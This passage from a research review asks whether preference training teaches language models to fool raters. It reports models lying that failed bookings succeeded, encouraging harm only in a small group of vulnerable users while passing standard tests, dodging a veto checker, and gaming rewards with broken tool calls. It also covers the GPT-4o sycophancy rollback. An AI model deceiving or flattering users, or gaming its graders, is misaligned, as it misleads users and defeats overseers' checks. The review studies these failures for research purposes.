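Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, with some exceptions in the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. In the booking tasks, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking at all. The false claims are rater-fooling in the strict sense, because the user approves a statement they cannot check. The therapy cases are different, because the user can see the answer but wants the wrong thing. If the same user could check more carefully, they would catch the false booking but not the bad advice.

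Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy chats so that only a small share of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and gave the model background information about each user. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave well with everyone else. The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the researchers report that the result holds without that description.

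Fresh ratings from the other 98% of users couldn't correct this, because those users never saw the bad answers. A spot check could easily miss it too. If 2% of conversations involve vulnerable users, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that do. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it did before training.

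The researchers tried two remedies that resemble what production developers do. One was to mix older safety data into every iteration, including the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. This was not particularly effective, even when the older data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on the flattery and toxicity tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

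They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This resembles the careful rater in the three-answer example, and it often helped. But in the booking tasks, once the veto stopped the policy from lying about bookings, the policy learned to subtly steer users away from booking instead, which the veto model was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political settings, the veto model caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the policy could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that got through. Over repeated rounds, training can reinforce harmful behaviour that the checker misses, so a checker with a blind spot can shift a policy from one harmful behaviour to another.

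These results show what repeated training does if some raters reward bad answers, but not how common such raters are. The researchers used only simulated users, which they wrote to approve of harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment also didn't include a model trained for equally long on feedback collected once, so it can't separate the effect of fresh feedback from that of more optimisation. It does show that fresh feedback isn't enough on its own to prevent exploitation.

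Williams and colleagues argue that real users would be easier to manipulate than paid annotators, and cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that the problem occurs with real people. The later re-examination weakens that evidence for the reading task and, to a lesser extent, for programming. Williams and colleagues also argue that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas users often reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversation. Annotators who talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did each week, lose some of this protection.

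## Do larger models fool raters more?

The experiments that came closest to measuring rater-fooling, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, used policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and companies often release much larger ones. Scaling up can change the size of the reward model, the size of the policy, and the policy's skill at the task relative to its raters. Larger reward models are harder to exploit. In most recent tests, larger policies exploit a flawed grader about as much as smaller ones, or less, and give better answers overall. The extent to which larger policies fool people probably depends on their skill relative to the raters', but the evidence on that is indirect.

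### Larger reward models

In the reinforcement learning formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, b sets how quickly quality declines. It fell by roughly the same amount each time the reward model's size was multiplied by a given factor, while a barely changed. As an invented example, take a = 1 and suppose that each tenfold increase in size lowers b by 0.05:

| b | KL divergence at the peak | Best gold reward |
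|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 41 | 2.24 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 0.25 | 403 | 5.02 |

Each step allows a bigger increase in optimisation than the one before. The trend can't go on forever, but it suggests that a developer with a large reward model can train much harder before quality falls.

The simulation may overstate the benefit of larger reward models, though. The gold model was also a language model with a scoring layer, built on the same GPT-3 design as the proxies, so a large proxy may imitate it more easily than it would imitate people. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not transfer. Using a larger proxy also didn't make up for having fewer than about 2,000 ratings, although this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to the setup. Wolf and colleagues also found a benefit from size, since combining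 old reward models helped only with the larger of their two proxies.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, so the size of the policy also determines how well it can learn the raters' preferences. Rafailov and colleagues compared models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. With the same penalty, the smallest drifted much further from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimise, and did so little or not at all with one of the three training methods.

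Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well answer length predicted what each model had learned to prefer. For each answer, they took the log ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, which serves as the model's implied reward, and regressed this on the answer's length. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. All three relied on length more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether from its size or from a tight KL budget, relies on simple features.

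Raters can see when an answer is too long. A larger model that relies less on length might learn what people value, or it might learn misleading features that are harder to notice. GPT-4 judged the summaries in this experiment, so we can't tell from the results which happened.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit a reward model faster. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model, and got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical for the two policies.

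One explanation they offer is that preference training mostly reweights answers the starting policy could already give. At the optimum, the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability doesn't depend on the policy's size, so a larger policy would start with better answers but not exploit the reward model's errors more strongly. However, they tested only two sizes, and they caution that neither policy was capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, so the pattern might not hold for stronger models.

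An older result from outside language models suggests the opposite. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine slightly wrong rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulation. With five of the rewards, true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size.

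In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Small agents learned to merge a car onto a highway by slowing the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars on the highway kept moving, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck. In Riverraid, by contrast, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the wrong reward did no harm.

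This is exploitation of a faulty reward, not rater-fooling, because anyone watching the stopped car would have objected. The agents also started from random networks, not from a model that already behaved reasonably. Still, the experiment shows that tests on small models can miss a problem that appears suddenly at a larger size. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing them with a smaller, trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

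Language-model experiments from 2026 mostly look more like the result from Gao and colleagues. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini determined the reward by checking each answer against a list of written criteria. At regular points in training, a panel of three stronger language models checked the same answers. The researchers measured how often all three panel models rejected a criterion that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met.

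This share started near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 points over training. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they improved more, but as training went on, a similar share of their new gains was false. GPT-4o-mini's scores ended up similar for all three. The larger policies trained for slightly fewer steps, which could hide a small difference.

Two other studies found that exploitation falls with capability but doesn't disappear. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on tests they could see and on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained image-and-text models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Even with the better reward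 design, the 32-billion-parameter model had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%. With the worse design, the reward favoured the wrong answers at every model size.

These results are evidence against the idea that larger policies are generally better at exploiting graders. But the graders were programs, which miss different things than people do.

### Agreeing with the user

A policy can also win approval by telling people what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. This is rater-fooling when the rater's belief is wrong. The best-known early evidence that sycophancy grows with model size comes from Perez and colleagues (2022), who used automatically generated tests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) says they found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Preference training doesn't seem to have been the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across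 Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found large models already agreed with users' opinions before preference training, which neither increased nor reduced the effect.

Google's PaLM models showed a similar trend. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used three of the same tasks, with 1,000 examples each, and found that sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by a further 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, raised sycophancy by an average of 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. Only later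 instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

More recent tests mostly ask whether a model abandons a correct factual answer, and here larger models do better:

- *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell with size and that larger models held on to correct answers more reliably when the user stated a wrong opinion.
- *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested medical questions on Qwen 3 models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. Resistance rose sharply with size in Qwen but less clearly in Llama, whose 8- and 70-billion-parameter models remained more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size.
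- *SyPS* (2026) found the lowest sensitivity to social cues in a 70-billion-parameter model, but models of 7 to 14 billion varied so much that size alone explained little.

The old and new results may not conflict. The early tests mostly covered opinions, such as political or philosophical views, so a larger model had no correct answer to give. On factual questions, a larger model is more likely to have learned the answer. Newer models were also trained differently, so comparing them with older ones can't isolate the effect of size.

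Yao and colleagues show why such rates are hard to interpret. They measured how strongly a model favoured its own answer over a wrong one, and how far a user's suggestion moved it towards the wrong one. A suggestion that shifts a model by 1.5 points on the log-odds scale can flip its answer if it started with a 1-point lead, but not if it started with a 2-point lead. A larger model may therefore change its answer less often even though users influence it just as much.

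Their own tests covered 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they can't show the effect of size, but they do compare stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. When a user objected to an answer in conversation without giving a reason, base models mostly kept it, but every version with further training changed its answer more often. That included versions trained only to imitate good answers, so preference training isn't the only possible source of this behavior.

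These tests had no human raters, but *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* found signs that larger models become more confident even when they abandon a correct answer. Mistakes that are rarer and made more confidently could be harder for a rater to catch.

### Skill relative to the rater

More capable policies may fool raters less because they can earn reward by solving the problem. A policy that can't solve it can raise its score only by making its answer look better. Consistent with this, SpecBench's stronger models made gains on hidden tests, and accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues repaired Wen and colleagues' reading experiment and gave the policy the full story.

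The opposing argument is that a capable policy makes mistakes that raters cannot see, which can happen even if training never teaches it to hide them. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, on which raters accept 20% of wrong answers, and 40 hard ones, on which they accept 60%. A small policy gets 30 of each wrong, and raters accept 24 of those 60 answers, a false positive rate of 40%. A larger policy gets 5 easy and 25 hard questions wrong, and raters accept 16 of those 30, a rate of 53%. The rate rises because a larger share of the mistakes are on hard questions, yet users would receive 16 accepted wrong answers instead of 24. A comparison between model sizes should therefore report both the false positive rate and the number of accepted wrong answers, or use only questions that both models get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

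Raters also can't safely assume that a large model will answer easy questions correctly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models do better on questions people find easy, but that scaling models up and tuning them did not make them reliable on those questions.

Larger models might also get better at presenting wrong answers persuasively, and current models can already persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with AI systems or human persuaders across four experiments. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters. In a separate test, the AI systems were more than three times as effective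 as professional canvassers at raising donations.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hurried raters who can't check sources may have the same weakness, which a long answer full of specific claims would exploit.

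But the ability to persuade does not show that preference training leads models to fool raters. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed finished models to persuade people, and did not compare models before and after preference training or across sizes. Their participants were discussing policy, not checking an answer for mistakes. The study shows that models have persuasive ability that preference training could bring out, but whether it does depends on what raters reward.

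A model doesn't have to be large to fool raters. Gao and colleagues mention an early case from Christiano and colleagues' work in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. That system was far simpler than a language model, but the people judging it could not see enough to tell that it wasn't grasping the ball.

A simple model shows when each argument wins. Suppose a policy that makes an honest attempt at a question is right with probability p. Raters approve right answers at rate t and honest failures at rate e. They approve the most convincing wrong answer the policy can write at rate w. Provided that t is greater than e, the honest attempt earns more approval when

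$$p\,t + (1-p)\,e > w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{w-e}{t-e}$$

With t = 0.8, e = 0.2 and w = 0.5, the threshold is 50%. Training would push a small policy that is right 30% of the time towards convincing wrong answers, and a larger one that is right 70% of the time towards honest attempts. But if the larger policy also writes more convincingly, raising w to 0.7, the threshold becomes 83% and training pushes that policy towards convincing wrong answers too. Scale therefore reduces rater-fooling if accuracy grows enough to stay above the threshold, and increases it if persuasiveness raises the threshold faster than accuracy grows. A real policy can also give right answers where it can and convincing wrong ones elsewhere.

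The raters' skill matters as much as the policy's. If raters can't tell right answers from honest failures, t and e are almost equal and a right answer gets almost no extra reward. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports something similar in simulations, where direct preference optimisation stopped working altogether when both the example answers and the comparisons were unreliable.

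When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger grader, the share of false gains on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21% throughout training, instead of climbing from 39% to 65%. Changing the grader made far more difference than using a policy more than four times the size. Even with the stronger grader, training improved scores on the written criteria, while judges who did not use the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers. The grader applied the criteria well, but the criteria left out things that mattered, such as factual errors and needless length.

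Developers also tend to use harder prompts as their models improve, as Meta did for Llama 3. Raters probably approve fewer right answers and more failures on harder questions. If t falls to 0.7, e rises to 0.4 and w is 0.6, the threshold is 67%. Within the same training run, a policy that is right on 90% of the old prompts and 50% of the new ones would get more reward from honest attempts on the old prompts but more from convincing wrong answers on the new ones.

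## What has been seen in systems trained for deployment?

Companies rarely publish what happens when they train a released model on human judgements. The main accounts come from OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic. OpenAI explained a failure after withdrawing the model, Cursor described its training method, and Anthropic researchers experimented on a preference model the company had used in production. None of the three reported how often people accepted the model's wrong answers, so there is no production figure to compare with the false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured. The accounts do give some idea of whether a developer ran into errors in its reward or errors in the human judgements behind it.

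### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

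Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless alone can increase flattery when combined, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 points lower, so training reduces flattery. With both changes, it scores 0.2 points higher, which at the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e², or about 7.

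OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent this. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The launch process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

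The A/B tests were badly suited to catching the problem because thumbs-up clicks were part of both the reward and the test. The expert testers provided the independent check, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the users' approval.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

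Press reporting differs from OpenAI's account on one point. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that is right, the problem was mainly that management overruled the people who had detected the sycophancy.

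OpenAI didn't disclose the weights of its rewards, the size of the A/B effects or how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. It also didn't say whether the primary signal came from paid annotators, AI judges or both. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks and that this reward model was too easy to overoptimise. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

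OpenAI also did not publish an ablation, so the thumbs data may not be the main cause. Memory is another possible cause. In tests on 14 models, *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

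The A/B results suggest that users did approve of the worse model, so at least part of the gain came from the raters' error, R^human − R*. Some of this was rater-fooling in the strict sense, for example if the model confirmed a false belief and the user didn't notice. But a user who recognised the flattery and enjoyed it wasn't mistaken about the answer, and is closer to the simulated therapy users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The speed of the backlash suggests that much of the sycophancy was easy to see. OpenAI's accounts don't give enough information to separate the two cases.

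### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer directly on the behaviour of its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. Cursor serves a version of the model, converts users' responses to its work into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so it can run more than thirty times in a week, the length of one of Anthropic's training rounds in 2022. The rewards therefore nearly always concern the current model's own work.

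In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the uncertainty, or how many cycles produced the gains.

They do describe two ways the model avoided penalties. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model could avoid a bad reward by issuing a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer would succeed at a task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns nothing, so training favours the broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which in the example earn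 −1 and make the attempt the better choice.

The second trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Composer learned this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward function didn't penalise asking too often. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

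Both cases are measurement gaming rather than rater-fooling, because neither trick persuaded a user that bad work was good. The broken calls worked because Cursor's software discarded the evidence, and the questions worked because the reward did not account for work left undone. Fresh data every five hours fixed neither problem, because the same faulty rules applied to each batch.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will complain, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a good argument for tricks that leave users with unfinished work, but a weaker one for code that runs at first and contains a fault nobody has noticed. Users keep such edits, and if the reward counts kept edits as successes, faulty code is rewarded as much as correct code. Users currently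 respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, which is too soon for many faults to appear. The 2.28% gain could therefore reflect better code, more convincing code or both. Comparing kept edits with later bug reports would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the published results don't include this comparison.

### Optimising against Claude 2's preference model

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on a production reward predates both cases. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had access to the preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That model had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements.

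"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user says they like it. Answer sycophancy is a change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. The paper tracked these under two forms of optimisation, picking the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and training Claude 2 with reinforcement learning.

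With the same preference model, best-of-n sampling reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased feedback and mimicry sycophancy. The two tests also used different prompts and starting models, and best-of-32 is light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5. A laboratory that had tried only best-of-n could have concluded that this preference model discouraged mimicry.

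Sharma and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling using the original preference model with sampling using a second version, which they made by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. The second version consistently selected less sycophantic answers, so using the original lost some truthfulness that a change of prompt could recover.

In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no reasons and the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. The agreeing answers usually lost to corrections that explained the user's mistake, but still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained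 corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the preference model to pick the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. With a judge that always preferred truthful answers, about 25% would have been sycophantic, presumably because the model had produced no truthful answer in those cases.

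The crowdworker result is evidence of rater-fooling, because some people preferred a false answer they could not check. The reinforcement learning result is weaker evidence. Nobody asked people to judge Claude 2's answers at successive stages of training, and the rise in sycophancy could reflect errors by the preference model as well as by its raters. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

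Later work on open models suggests that much of their sycophancy is usually present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters, testing each family after every stage of training. Models that had only learned to imitate good answers already had at least 92% of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the OLMo 3 family, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

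These models were trained with DPO or a similar method, without clicks from live users, so their results can't establish what happened to GPT-4o, where OpenAI compared an update with the version before it. The results do mean that a released model's sycophancy is, on its own, poor evidence that human ratings caused it.

### Users are not annotators

The new reward in the GPT-4o episode came from users' clicks, whereas Wen and colleagues paid raters to judge whether an answer was correct, so the episode does not clearly confirm their result at a larger scale.

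A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is often judging an answer about their own beliefs, writing or plans. They see one answer, have no instructions and can choose whether to rate it. An annotator usually compares two answers under written guidelines, and the developer can check the work and retrain or replace the annotator. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold-model experiments, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions they were judging, and the researchers expected this to make the crowdworkers' feedback more reliable.

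*From Preference Data to Personalization* gives some idea of the size of the difference. It compares the Anthropic crowdworker comparisons, votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, and checked whether people preferred the more agreeable one. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

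| Claims by the user | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Across all claims, crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than Arena users did. But when a user made an invalid moral claim, where agreement does harm, Arena users strongly preferred the answer that agreed, crowdworkers preferred it only slightly, and the Community Alignment annotators tended to prefer the one that did not. A developer who replaced annotators with users could therefore see little change in the average preference for agreement but a large increase in the preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims.

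The three groups rated different conversations with different models, and Arena votes are a different kind of feedback from thumbs-up clicks, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the raters. The two annotator groups also differ from each other, which suggests that instructions and recruitment matter as well as payment.

Users may sometimes be better judges than paid raters. A programmer who runs an agent's code and works with it for an hour may learn more about its quality than Wen and colleagues' raters could in ten minutes, and also knows what they asked for and why. For checkable work, user feedback might catch errors that paid raters would accept, but for advice and opinions it seems more likely to reward agreement. In either case, evidence about one kind of feedback can't easily replace evidence about the other, and there is no public equivalent of the GPT-4o post-mortem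 for the annotator pipelines that Anthropic and Meta have documented.

### What system cards track

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began to publish sycophancy scores. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives scores on conversations resembling production traffic, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying ones.

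OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This is a sensible remedy, but it makes the improvement harder to interpret. As with the veto model in Williams and colleagues' booking tasks, training may have favoured whatever the grader missed, and an evaluation with a similar grader would miss it too. The measurement on real traffic shows that the gain extended beyond the test prompts, but not that people would agree with the grader about the answers it passed.

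The same card reports how often OpenAI's reasoning models gave deceptive responses on tasks with some obstacle, such as a browsing tool that returned errors. With broken browsing tools, the rate fell from 61% for the earlier model o3 to 11% for GPT-5. On coding tasks, it fell from 47% to 17%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks of these kinds and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The card says that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because doing so earns a high reward, which is the mechanism behind rater-fooling. But the rates include all deceptive responses, and nobody measured how many of them a user would have believed.

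To validate an automatic fact-checker with web access, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and the people and the checker agreed 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the checker tended to have caught more real errors than the people had. These people were assigned to check facts, so ordinary raters comparing whole answers probably miss more. OpenAI doesn't say whether training had made the errors harder to catch.

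The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Readers therefore can't combine GPT-5's sycophancy score with scores from later cards to show a trend. The safest comparisons are between models that OpenAI tested together, usually a new release and its predecessors. These can show an improvement on the chosen measure, but they don't show how errors outside that measure have changed.

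### Why incidents do not give a rate

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and had withdrawn one of them. That ratio is not an estimate of how often production training goes wrong, because OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy evaluation during that year and milder cases could have gone unnoticed. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

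More generally, the public record of incidents includes only failures that someone noticed, so it would omit any that fooled every rater, tester and user. Suppose production training produces ten obvious failures and ten subtle ones, and developers or users catch nine of the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones. Nine of the ten recorded incidents are then obvious, although the two kinds were equally common. Once developers have corrected those ten, nine of the ten failures left in the models are subtle.

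This affects rater-fooling more than gaming of a measurement. Cursor could see its model's editing rate fall on a chart without knowing whether any particular edit was right. Rater-fooling raises approval, which looks like success on a developer's charts. The known production cases should therefore overrepresent crude exploits and visible flattery. Even a clean record is weak evidence of reliability, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

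Random samples of conversations don't depend on complaints, and they give rates rather than counts of incidents. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. But the classifier looked for behavior such as unwillingness to push back and undeserved praise. It would have counted a wrong answer as free of sycophancy if Claude gave it frankly and defended it when challenged, even if the person believed it.

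## How could the difference between laboratory and production be measured?

No laboratory study described so far has both used several rounds of human ratings and measured the false positive rate, and the developers who run such rounds have not published that rate. A direct test would train some policies with one round and others with several, using the same raters and questions, and change one thing at a time.

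### Four arms

Suppose each arm of the experiment has a budget of 20,000 ratings.

| Arm | Ratings | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 20,000 of the starting model's answers | Fitted once | Trained once |
| Four rounds, frozen | The same 20,000 | The same one throughout | Continues from the previous round |
| Four rounds, refreshed | 5,000 per round, on the current policy's answers | Refitted each round on all ratings so far | Continues from the previous round |
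| Four rounds, refreshed and restarted | 5,000 per round, on the current policy's answers | Refitted each round on all ratings so far | Restarts from the starting model |

Each row changes one thing from the row above: the amount of optimisation, then whether the reward model is updated as the policy changes, then whether drift carries over between rounds. The first row is a typical laboratory run, and the last is close to Anthropic's 2022 procedure. There is no arm with a frozen reward model and a restarted policy, because every round would repeat the first.

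Running all four arms at two or more policy sizes would show whether the results depend on scale. The reward model should stay the same size while the policy grows, since a larger reward model is harder to exploit and could hide the effect of policy size.

The ratings have to come from people, because the experiment is about their mistakes. The first two arms can share 20,000 ratings. The other two can take their first 5,000 from the same pool, but each then needs 15,000 more. The total is 50,000 ratings, or 2,500 hours at three minutes each, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study. The experimenters would also have to repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs of the same procedure can produce quite different policies, and adding raters would not reduce that variation.

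*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that would help here. The test compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The paper builds on an earlier method that also included positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect. For rater-fooling, a positive control could be a policy instructed to mislead. If raters accept its wrong answers no more often than an ordinary policy's, the experiment probably can't detect subtler effects either.

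### Comparing at equal drift

Arms trained for the same number of steps end up at different distances from the starting model. Continued policies also carry drift into each new round, as happened in Wolf and colleagues' study. If the continued arm fooled more raters, the cause could be continuing from the previous round's policy or just more optimisation. To separate the two, the experimenters should save each policy often, measure its KL divergence from the original model, and compare arms at preset divergences such as 25, 50, 100 and 200.

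Researchers should also compare the arms at the end of training, because those models are closer to what a developer would release. Suppose raters accept 55% of wrong answers in the frozen arm and 45% in the refreshed arm at KL 50. The developer stops the frozen arm there because quality is falling, but keeps training the refreshed arm to KL 150, where raters accept 58%. In this example, refreshing reduces rater-fooling at equal KL but increases it in the finished model, because the developer could train for longer.

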